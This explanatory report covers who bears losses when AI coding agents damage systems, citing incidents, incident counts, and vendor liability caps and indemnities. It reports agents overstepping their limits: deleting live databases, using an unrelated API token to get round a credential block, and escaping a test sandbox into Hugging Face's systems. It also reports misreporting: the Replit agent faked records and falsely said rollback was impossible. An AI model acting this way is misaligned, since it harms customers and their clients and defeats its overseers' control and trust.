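# Insurance and contract terms for damage caused by AI coding agents

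## What is an AI coding agent, and who can bear a loss it causes?

An AI coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software work itself, such as editing code, running commands and deploying changes. Many businesses let these agents work on live systems that their clients depend on. When an agent deletes a database or takes a service offline, someone has to bear the cost of restoring the data, the lost income and perhaps the clients' claims. Contracts between the companies involved, the general law and insurance policies together determine who pays.

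### How a coding agent works

A developer types an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to fix some failing tests. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result and repeats. To fix the failing tests, the agent runs them to see the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests again. A long task can involve dozens of such actions in sequence.

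A coding agent consists of a language model, which decides each next step, and a program around it, which Anthropic calls the harness. The harness gives the model access to files and the command line and checks its permissions. Different companies can supply the model and the harness, which complicates disputes over who is at fault.

The agent can do whatever the developer could do through the command line, including sending commands to a remote database. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can reverse a bad edit with a few keystrokes. It has no equivalent way to undo changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems.

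Permissions determine which actions go ahead without a person's approval. OpenAI divides the controls on its agent, Codex, into a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, and an approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a range of settings for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent must ask before doing anything except reading. In auto mode, it can do almost anything without asking, but a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. By default, the blocked actions include production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and commands that tear down infrastructure. Another mode removes this review, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode by default, although the company warns that this mode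 "does not guarantee safety".

A rule in the settings is also stronger than a request in the chat. If a developer types "don't deploy yet", the reviewing model will block a deployment, but that message can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. A deny rule in the settings is supposed to apply in every mode. However, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' file access, lists user reports of deny rules that Claude Code ignored and of a read-only planning mode that let destructive commands through. Other safeguards are only written advice to the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints one agent's safety instructions, which tell it to ask before dropping database tables or overwriting shared code.

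The passwords and keys an agent can reach matter as much as its formal permissions. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt a 2025 accident offline and asked current models to fix a broken search in a demonstration app. The project's tests used the same database as the live site and recreated one of its tables on every run. An agent that ran the tests to check its fix, as a careful programmer would, therefore deleted 1,206 live records. This happened in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, the tests used a temporary database and no records were lost.

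Since the task and the models were the same in both versions, the customer's set-up determined whether the result was a routine test or a disaster. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 reported events, likewise attributes agent failures in general to a model's behaviour combined with the credentials, tools and authority that people have given it. A vendor facing a claim can therefore argue that the credentials caused the loss, while the customer can argue that the model did.

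### The parties

The model provider trains and serves the underlying AI model. The vendor sells the coding agent and may also be the model provider, as Anthropic is for Claude Code. The cloud host runs the servers and databases. The customer is the business that runs the agent, on its own systems or its clients'. Those clients can also bear a loss, as can third parties who have no contract with any of the others.

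An accident in April 2026 involved nearly every kind of party that can bear a loss. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the live database and its backups in a single call to Railway, the cloud host. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Cursor's maker was the vendor, Anthropic the model provider, PocketOS the customer and the rental firms its clients.

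A customer in this position usually has contracts with the vendor, the host and its own clients. It may have no contract with the model provider if the vendor buys the model and resells its output as part of the agent. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that dividing responsibility among the vendor, the business and the AI system is often harder than in a typical claim over a professional's or supplier's mistake.

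Insurers use different names for these roles. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms foundation model providers, downstream developers and deployers, which correspond roughly to model providers, vendors and customers. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the market that the paper recommends.

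### The losses

A first-party loss is one the customer suffers directly, such as the cost of restoring data or income lost during an outage. A third-party loss falls on somebody else, who may then claim it from the customer or the vendor. Most accidents with a coding agent can cause both kinds of loss.

| Kind of loss | First-party: the customer's own cost | Third-party: what others may claim |
|---|---|---|
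| Deleted data | Restoring or recreating the records | Clients' losses, if the records were theirs or they relied on them |
| Outage | Lost income and emergency work | Clients' lost business |
| Faulty code found later | Finding and repairing the fault | Losses of clients and users who relied on the code |
| Leaked data | Investigation and notices to the people affected | Claims by the people and firms whose data leaked |
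| Unexpected cloud bills | The bill | Usually nothing, unless the agent ran on a client's account |
| Harm to outsiders | Little beyond damaged reputation | The outsiders' losses |

Whether a loss is first-party or third-party can depend on who owns the affected system. A shop whose agent deletes the shop's own order history has a first-party loss. If a software contractor's agent runs the same command and deletes the same records while working for the shop, the contractor faces a third-party claim.

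The size of the loss varies just as much. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. They therefore argue that an insurer has to price the risk by looking at the customer, the task and the record of what the agent did, because the product's name is not enough.

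Of these losses, those from faulty code take the longest to appear. A business will notice a deleted database within minutes, but a bug may sit in working software for months before it costs anyone money. By then the business may struggle to show where the code came from. In *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Charpentier (2026) says an insurer would ask who specified the function, who generated the code, who reviewed the change and who approved its release. Traditional software teams usually document these steps, but one person using conversational tools may do most of them in an afternoon and leave little record.

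Runaway usage is less well documented in public than deletion. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public complaints about coding agents, mentions a schedule that was capped at 17 runs but started 116, according to the user's own reading of the logs. Where the vendor or cloud host charges by use, this kind of failure adds directly to the customer's bill.

### Error and attack

An agent can cause any of these losses through its own mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. In the best-known attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, email or file. An attacker can also tamper with a software package or tool the agent uses.

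Insurers often treat damage from an agent's mistake differently from damage caused by an attacker, even when the damage looks the same. Cyber policies were developed mainly to cover break-ins. When an agent deletes records using valid credentials, there is no intruder, so there may be nothing to trigger the policy, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A customer might therefore be covered if a criminal tricked its agent into deleting a database, but not if the agent deleted it by mistake.

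Mistakes seem to cause real damage more often than attacks do. Wang and colleagues collected public reports about AI agents of all kinds, first published between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 incidents in their main set that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, and only two involved prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had staged on commercial products were prompt injections. AI models assigned the labels, and when another model relabelled the 72 incidents, it agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. Public reports are not a random sample, and a victim may never notice a subtle injection, so the true share of attacks could be higher. But the gap is so wide that I still expect ordinary error to cause most accidents involving coding agents at present.

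Many of these errors start with an agent doing more than its user wanted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions and placed about 10% of the misalignment episodes it found in this category. In one recurring pattern, the agent took a question about the code as permission to change it.

The same incident can also be an error for one company and an attack for another. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test escaped from their isolated environment, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wang and colleagues record that no attacker directed them. OpenAI had a test go wrong, while Hugging Face suffered an intrusion much like those that cyber policies exist to cover. The agents were test subjects, not a customer's coding tool, but the same difference could arise whenever a coding agent enters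 a third party's system without permission.

### Insurance terms

The premium is the price a business pays for a policy, usually for one year. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and a sublimit is a lower maximum for one kind of loss. The retention is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays. An exclusion removes a particular risk or type of loss from the cover. An endorsement is a document that adds to, deletes from or changes a standard policy. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to accept a risk, on what conditions and at what price.

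Retention and limit together fix the payment for a covered loss. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, and leaving aside their adjustments for shared costs and uncertain blame, it is

min(max(S − D, 0), C)

where S is the size of the loss, D the retention (they call it the deductible) and C the limit. Suppose a loss of $400,000, a retention of $50,000 and a limit of $250,000. The loss exceeds the retention by $350,000, the insurer pays its limit of $250,000, and the policyholder is left with $150,000.

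Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk once someone else will pay for the consequences. For example, a company whose developers approve every command its coding agent runs might buy cover for deleted data, then let the agent run commands without approval and give it the password to the live database. Work would go faster, and the insurer would bear most of the added risk. A retention restrains this a little, because the company still pays part of each loss itself. Policy conditions, such as a ban on giving agents live credentials, can restrain it more if the insurer can check that the company follows them.

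Adverse selection arises before a contract is signed, when the riskiest businesses are the keenest to buy insurance and the insurer cannot tell them from the others. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of careful and careless users of coding agents, with average claims of $1,000 a year for each careful user and $9,000 for each careless one. A single price of $5,000 would just cover its claims. But if the careful firms see that they are overpaying and leave, the insurer has only careless customers and needs $9,000 from each. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern of overpayment in a simulated portfolio. With one flat price per product, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per insured task, while financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Those sums depend on assumptions about customers and damage, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence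 of actual prices.

Much of underwriting is meant to address these two problems. The insurer asks about permissions, backups and credentials before the sale to separate careful customers from careless ones, and makes some of the answers binding so that customers stay careful after they buy the policy.

### Who pays, in what order

The contracts are the starting point for working out who bears a loss. The vendor's terms may cap what the customer can recover or exclude whole kinds of damage. Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning knock-on losses such as missed income. A contract can also include an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to bear specified losses or claims that fall on the other.

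General law (statutes and court decisions) can make a contract term unenforceable. It also governs claims by third parties, who never agreed to any terms.

Insurance comes third. It reimburses a policyholder for a loss that contract and law have left with that policyholder, subject to the policy's wording, retention and limit. It does not determine who was at fault. Payment does not always follow this order, since an insurer may pay its customer first and then pursue the vendor in the customer's place (subrogation). The insurer generally gets no better claim than the customer had, so a liability cap in the vendor's terms also limits what the insurer can recover.

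The customer normally bears whatever remains of a first-party loss. Whatever remains of a third-party loss falls on the company the law holds liable or, if that company cannot pay, on the client or stranger who suffered the damage.

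## What damage have coding agents caused, and how often?

Coding agents have deleted live databases, interrupted cloud services and erased work that had no backup. In the best-documented cases the owners eventually got their data back, so the lasting harm was mostly lost staff time and disrupted business. Vendors and hosts responded with apologies, product changes and, in one case, a refund.

### Accidents on live systems

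Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing it. He had declared a freeze on all changes to the live system, but the agent still had access to the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Trout and colleagues add that it faked about 4,000 records.

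The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He recovered the data anyway, and told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer. If a business had believed the agent, it might have paid to rebuild records that still existed and then claimed for the expense.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones automatically, which removes the access that made the accident possible. A refund normally returns what the customer paid for the product, regardless of how much damage it caused.

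The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is better documented, because the customer and the cloud host each published an account. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and searched for another way to get access. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, the host. The agent used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

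Several safeguards failed at once. The agent's written rules told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which programs use, deleted the volume immediately. The backups also disappeared from view. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, acknowledges that the website made the most powerful kind of token the easiest to create. It also says that narrower tokens were available, whereas Crane had written that every token was effectively all-powerful. The outcome of a dispute over the loss could depend heavily on which account is right.

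More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and he restored a three-month-old backup. Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that this backup was lost too, but Crane's account contradicts that. On Saturday, drivers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. He also contacted lawyers. Railway recovered the database soon afterwards and now delays all deletions by 48 hours, but it did not offer compensation in its post.

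An estimate of the loss made that Saturday would have included three months of missing bookings, while one made after the recovery would have covered mainly the disruption and the emergency work.

Crane also published a "confession" in which the model listed the rules it had broken. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after the event, and Replit's agent had been wrong even about a rollback, which is easy to check. The command that deleted the volume appears in both accounts and is much better evidence.

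In another case, an AI agent ran a command that deleted a production database, which the engineer Alexey Grigorev described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, using Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy entire systems of servers, networks and databases. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised him not to put the new site on the same infrastructure as his course platform, DataTalks.Club. Grigorev did not think a second set-up was worth the trouble or the cost.

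Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a mistake in setting up a new laptop. The automation could no longer distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove, and it erased the course platform, years of records and the recovery snapshots. Grigorev restored the database, but he now pays 10% more for AWS.

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether AI caused an outage. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It said that the brief interruption affected one service, which customers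 use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

Both explanations could be true, because the access controls may have permitted a deletion that the agent then chose to make. Amazon was the vendor, host and customer, so it had nobody else to claim from. If these were separate companies, who paid could depend on how the same disagreement was resolved.

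A badly designed warning can also fail. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a request about a single database field that ended with 87 tables deleted, because the project's settings pointed at the live database. Prisma's tool warns about data loss, but its error message also includes the option that overrides the warning. An agent trying to finish its task may follow that suggestion.

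Reports from the second half of 2026 include larger losses but give less detail. In July, the Russian-language news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) said that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a developer's database. Backups saved only part of the data. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that deletes through such a link can remove the original files.

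A loss in October may have been even bigger. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes months of lost work and a programme that could not air, though the agent may not have been a coding agent.

Agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a model it was testing in July 2026 had submitted malicious code to a real software project.

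### Counts of incidents

Published counts of these accidents differ widely, mainly because they count different things. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started from 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026. They kept the 344 relevant to businesses, and in 188 of those an AI system had caused harm with no attacker involved. Their company, Cyera, sells data security products.

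In 65 of the cases, the system deleted data or code. Almost all of these involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without confirmation. The totals are approximate, because the accompanying chart shows 69 deletions rather than 65, and 10 cases of financial harm rather than the 19 given in the text.

Only 27 of the 188 cases date from January to November 2025, about two and a half a month. If nearly all of the other 161 came in the following six months, the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. Halamish and Tokarev plausibly attribute the increase to businesses adopting tools that can act unattended, but publicity probably contributed too, because people are more likely to report a deletion once similar stories have been in the news.

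StackGen, which sells a platform for running IT operations, counted far fewer cases than Cyera. Channel Dive reports that StackGen analyzed almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents had wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. Cyera's count includes complaints that individual developers posted on GitHub, such as one about a session that ran unattended for 40 minutes and deleted user profiles and applications from a Windows drive. A stricter standard of documentation would exclude many of these complaints.

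Some of the largest outages do not belong in either count. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) links some of the November 2026 failures, which affected banks and the US National Security Agency, to patches for security flaws that AI had found. AI gave those organisations more to fix, which is different from a coding agent breaking the system it is working on.

### Surveys and claims

Surveys can pick up accidents that companies keep private. In July and August 2026, Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these, 81% said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

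This figure is the share of companies that had at least one incident, so a brief slowdown counts as much as a lost database. It covers AI coding tools in general, including some that only suggest code for a person to accept. Undo chose companies with complex, mission-critical software, so the result may not apply to a typical business. According to the survey, 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the engineers fully understood it. Many of the incidents were therefore probably caused by ordinary bugs that engineers missed, rather than by agents acting uncontrollably.

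The insurance industry's most quoted figure comes from Gallagher, an insurance broker. It found in 2026 that one in five insurance professionals said their insured clients had already suffered losses linked to AI risk, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). The share of businesses with losses could be much lower, because an insurance professional may deal with hundreds of businesses and needs only one loss among them to answer yes. If each respondent had 100 clients and the losses were independent, a loss rate of about one client in 450 would produce Gallagher's result. The question also covered every kind of AI risk, and a reported loss may not have led to a claim.

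No insurer appears to have published a count of claims for damage done by coding agents. Trout and colleagues say that insurers often choose not to pool their loss data, even though exemptions from competition law would let them. They also cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that do not mention AI. An insurer could therefore record a claim for a database deleted by an agent as an ordinary cyber claim, without noting the agent's role.

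### Incidents compared with usage

Wider use of AI should cause more accidents, so the rate per unit of use is more informative than the total. The best-known estimate of that rate is in a report by Trout and colleagues. The report has 37 authors, including staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, researchers at Stanford and MIT, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the estimate was made by the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which benefits if insurers come to believe that agents are getting safer to cover. The report states that contributors other than the lead author do not necessarily endorse all of it.

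The company built one index of incidents and one of usage, and set both to 1 in 2023. It estimates that incidents grew by roughly 100% a year until 2025 and usage by roughly 350%. At those rates, incidents quadrupled over the two years and usage grew about 20-fold (4.5 × 4.5), so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The unrounded indices give almost the same result.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Average change per year |
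|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 3.77 | +94% |
| Usage | 1 | 19.26 | +339% |
| Incidents per unit of use | 1 | 0.196 | −56% |

Incidents still nearly quadrupled over the period. The rate fell only because usage grew much faster.

The incident index includes very little about coding agents. It averages four series: entries in a public database of AI incidents, OpenAI's figures on harmful content, Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and child-safety reports, and lawsuits over generative AI. The usage index relies heavily on the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini. Deletions per coding session could have risen throughout these two years without either index showing it.

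Trout and colleagues call the data "too noisy and too short in temporal coverage" to support strong conclusions. They have only three annual data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. The incident index combines actual harm, lawsuits that only allege harm, and misuse that the companies stopped in time. A company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it and so appear less safe. Press attention increases the number of reported incidents, and some businesses reduce it by hiding their failures.

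To test the result, the company recalculated the ratio with one or two of the series left out. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, and with only one series left out, it ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its starting level. One unusual series is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole decline. The test cannot correct a bias that most of the series share, such as businesses' reluctance to disclose failures.

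OpenAI's figures alone show a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's measure of harmful content grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of harmful content to messages fell by about an eighth. The combined indices imply an average annual fall of more than half. Trout and colleagues point out that better detection at OpenAI could explain part of the difference. Even so, the 80% figure is too unreliable to use in pricing cover for coding agents.

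A lower incident rate would not necessarily make AI cheaper to insure. Trout and colleagues believe the worst losses are growing. They contrast a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. If incidents per unit of use fell by 80% but the average incident became five times as expensive, the cost per unit of use would stay the same.

### What the accidents cost

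There is no public data series on dollar losses caused by coding agents, only figures for isolated incidents. Halamish and Tokarev mention a $47,000 incident that a limit on the agent's spending could have reduced to $200, and Crane refers to a deletion in a content management system that cost $57,000. A user complained that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, between his own trading accounts when he had asked it only to close one position. He may have lost much less than the amount moved.

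These sums come from the few cases that someone chose to publicise, so their average would be a poor guide to the typical accident. Even Crane, who documented his accident in unusual detail, gave no total for the loss. An insurer would have to estimate the PocketOS loss from the hours of emergency work, the bookings that the rental firms lost and any credits that PocketOS gave them.

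## What do vendors' terms and indemnities promise?

Vendors of coding agents promise very little compensation when an agent damages a customer's systems. Their standard business terms exclude lost profits, limit most other claims to the past year's fees and make the customer responsible for checking the agent's work. The vendors do promise to defend customers against claims that the agent's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but that promise doesn't cover damage such as a deleted database.

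### Which contract applies

A business's rights depend on both who made the agent and how the business bought it. Anthropic applies its commercial terms to Claude Code on Team, Enterprise and API accounts, and its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*. A start-up whose developers each pay for a Max plan may therefore have no business contract with Anthropic. Under the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), those developers are responsible for everything they submit and for the actions Claude takes.

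Amazon and Google host Anthropic's models on their cloud platforms. A company that uses Claude Code through either platform does so under its existing commercial agreement, unless it has arranged something else with Anthropic. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for both platforms in its *Service Specific Terms*, so a customer would have to claim from Amazon or Google for a loss caused by the platform.

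GitHub has a similar split. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, its own agreement covers businesses that buy from it directly, while Microsoft's agreement covers those that buy through Microsoft. GitHub also retired its old terms for Copilot, its coding assistant, for subscriptions and renewals from March 5, 2026, according to *GitHub Copilot Product Terms* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Two firms using the same version of Copilot could therefore have different rights after the same accident, depending on whom they bought it from and when they subscribed or renewed.

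Replit has separate terms for commercial and non-commercial users, and last updated its Commercial Agreement in February (Replit, 2026). Anysphere, which makes Cursor, has a Master Services Agreement for businesses and shorter terms for users without one. Cursor's owner has renamed the product Grok Build.

### What the business terms exclude

The table compares the business terms for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. The main clauses for Codex come from the version of OpenAI's Services Agreement that took effect on May 31, 2025. OpenAI replaced that version on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, so new customers should check each clause against the current one. The duty to oversee agents comes from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November.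 The Cursor column follows Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*.

| | Anthropic, Claude Code | OpenAI, Codex | Anysphere, Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | June 17, 2025 | May 31, 2025; service terms November 13, 2026 | In force December 2026 |
| Warranty that the product works | None ("as is") | Works as documented in all material respects | Works substantially as documented |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the previous 12 months |
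| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded as an indirect loss | Excluded, even if direct |
| Lost data | Excluded, at least as an indirect loss | Not mentioned | Excluded, even if direct |
| Exception for gross negligence | None | Lifts the cap and the exclusion | Lifts the cap only |
| Checking the agent's work | Customer decides where it needs human review | Customer evaluates output and oversees agents | Customer bears the risks of output and automatic execution |
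| Backups | No express duty | No express duty | Customer must keep them |
| Preview features | No indemnity; cap of $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | No indemnity or liability | No liability |

The caps are nearly identical, but the other terms in the table could decide whether a customer recovers anything. A cap only limits what a vendor owes, so the customer must first show that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty. OpenAI and Anysphere promise that the product will work broadly as documented. If the documentation described a setting that blocks destructive commands and the agent ignored it, a customer of either company could argue that the vendor had broken its warranty. Anthropic makes no such promise, which would matter to the Claude Code users who reported that the agent had ignored their deny rules.

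The customer must then show that the contract allows compensation for the type of loss. Direct losses follow naturally from the failure, while indirect or consequential losses depend on the customer's circumstances. The cost of restoring a deleted database looks direct and a sale that fell through during the outage looks indirect, though courts do not always draw the line in the same place. Anthropic's terms list lost data as an example of indirect loss, so a customer could still argue that restoration is a direct cost. Anysphere's terms rule out that argument by excluding lost data, revenue and profits "whether direct or indirect".

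Some of these terms expand the vendor's liability if it was grossly negligent, which roughly means extremely careless. In that case, OpenAI lifts both its cap and its exclusion of indirect losses. Anysphere lifts only its cap, so it could still refuse to pay for lost data or income, as far as the law allows. OpenAI also accepts liability for indirect losses if it breaches its security commitments, but the 12-month cap still applies to them.

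Anysphere's terms are the most explicit about agents that act alone. Cursor may include a feature that runs the code it suggests without anyone reviewing it. A customer that turns this on assumes "all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", including system outages and data loss. If PocketOS had enabled this feature under these terms, Anysphere could have relied on this clause without needing the liability cap.

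The backup clause covers only "Customer Data", meaning material the customer has submitted to Cursor. A live database at a separate cloud host might not count, even if the agent had the password to it. But this would rarely help the customer, because the exclusion of lost data is not limited to Customer Data.

Anthropic leaves customers to judge whether output suits their purpose and where a person should review it. OpenAI goes further for "dots and related agentic features". Customers are responsible for the actions these agents take, and must give them suitable limits and review what they do, with more care where the consequences could be worse. Codex is plausibly a "related" feature, but the same document has a separate section on Codex, which deals only with third-party licences for the code, so a customer could dispute whether the rule on agents applies. Winning that dispute would help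 the customer little, because the main agreement already makes customers solely responsible for how they use output.

Vendors have added some of this wording recently. In June 2025, Anysphere began warning Cursor users that suggestions may contain errors and that users bear the risks of relying on them (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). The cloud host Vercel also announced changes to its terms on shared responsibility when an AI acts in a customer's account, whether the AI is Vercel's own or a third-party tool the customer has connected (*Updates to legal terms*).

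### What a cap is worth

Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month for a coding agent, or $24,000 over the past 12 months. The agent breaks its online shop for 13 hours, as long as the interruption that followed Kiro's deletion at Amazon. The shop loses $10,000 of profit an hour and spends $20,000 on emergency repairs:

13 × $10,000 + $20,000 = $150,000

If L is the total loss, E the part that the contract excludes and F the fees that set the cap, the most the customer can recover is

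min(L − E, F)

Here the exclusion of lost profits removes $130,000 from the claim. The remaining $20,000 in repair costs is below the cap, so the company can recover at most $20,000 and bears the other $130,000 itself. If the repairs had cost $60,000, the cap would have reduced the claim to $24,000.

A newer customer could recover less, because after three months it would have paid only $6,000, even though its shop could lose just as much in an outage. Anysphere's cap is also cumulative, so any payout for one accident reduces what the customer can recover for the next.

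Other terms set very different caps for the same $2,000 a month. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, for Cursor users without a business agreement, cap liability at six months' payments instead of 12. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, Replit's non-commercial terms cap it at the past year's payments or $100, whichever is more. GitHub caps its liability for preview software at a fixed sum.

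| Terms | Formula | Cap after a year at $2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, business terms | Past 12 months' fees | $24,000 |
| Replit, non-commercial terms | Past year's payments or $100, whichever is more | $24,000 |
| Cursor without a business agreement | Past six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | $12,000 |
| Anthropic preview features | $1,000 or past 12 months' fees, whichever is less | $1,000 |
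| GitHub preview software | Fixed sum, for direct damages only | $500 |
| OpenAI and Cursor preview features | No liability | $0 |

Liability caps are very small for a single developer. Cursor's individual terms cap its liability at $120 for someone who pays $20 a month. If Replit's promised refund to Jason Lemkin covered a full year's payments, it would equal the most that Replit's non-commercial terms normally allow.

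Previews carry the lowest liability caps because vendors offer them for testing. GitHub warns that preview software "may delete your data" and forbids customers to use it in production or on live customer data. A business that connects a preview of an agent feature to its live database could therefore breach its contract and have any claim limited to the lower cap.

The cost of bringing a claim further reduces what a customer can gain under a small liability cap. Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes to arbitration, while Anysphere requires customers to sue in one of two Texas counties. A company that could win at most $20,000 might spend more than that on lawyers.

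Anysphere's time limits could also prevent customers from suing over faulty code that takes months to cause damage. Customers have one year to bring a federal claim and two years to bring a state claim, counted from the event that gave rise to the dispute. If a court decided that this event was the agent writing the code, both deadlines would have passed by the time a bug that stayed hidden for 25 months took the service down.

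### How an indemnity works

Suppose a business releases an app that contains a function written by Claude Code, and a competitor sues the business for copying protected software. The business must promptly notify Anthropic, cooperate and let Anthropic run the defence. Anthropic then defends the case and pays any damages the court awards, or whatever an arbitrator awards under a settlement Anthropic has approved. Anthropic does not promise to pay for rewriting the app.

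Anthropic's indemnity covers only customers who have paid for the service and followed the terms. It does not cover a claim to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes to the output, or from combining the output with technology that Anthropic did not provide. It also excludes patented inventions contained in the output, trademark claims over the output's use in trade, and cases where the customer should have known it was infringing.

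These exceptions matter more for code than for most other output because developers usually edit what an agent writes and combine it with their existing software. The indemnity should still apply if the competitor's complaint is about the agent's function alone, but if the complaint is about how the function works with the rest of the app, Anthropic can argue that the combination caused the problem.

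OpenAI and Anysphere make similar promises with similar exceptions. Both also withdraw the indemnity for output if the customer has disabled the product's filters or safety features, and OpenAI withdraws it even if the customer just didn't use the relevant ones. A company that wants this protection therefore has reason to keep a record of its settings.

The liability cap does not apply to these indemnities. In the example above, Anthropic could owe a customer millions over a copyright claim, even though the cap for that customer's ordinary losses was $24,000. Google and IBM have also offered intellectual property protection for AI output, but it generally does not cover users of the free versions, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers*.

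GitHub has extended its protection to features still in testing. It announced in *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) that volume customers would have an uncapped indemnity for these previews and their output from July 9, 2025. The indemnity applies only if the customer's main agreement already provides for the defence of third-party claims. For AI previews, the customer must also follow GitHub's acceptable-use policies, Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services and the precautions in Microsoft's copyright commitment. GitHub's $500 cap still applies if a preview deletes the customer's own data.

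None of these promises covers operational damage. The indemnities in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere business terms cover only intellectual property claims, and GitHub's preview terms only carry over the defence in the customer's main agreement. If a coding agent deleted a software company's database and its clients sued over lost bookings, the company would have to defend itself. It could try to recover from the vendor what it paid the clients, but the vendor would invoke its liability cap and exclusions.

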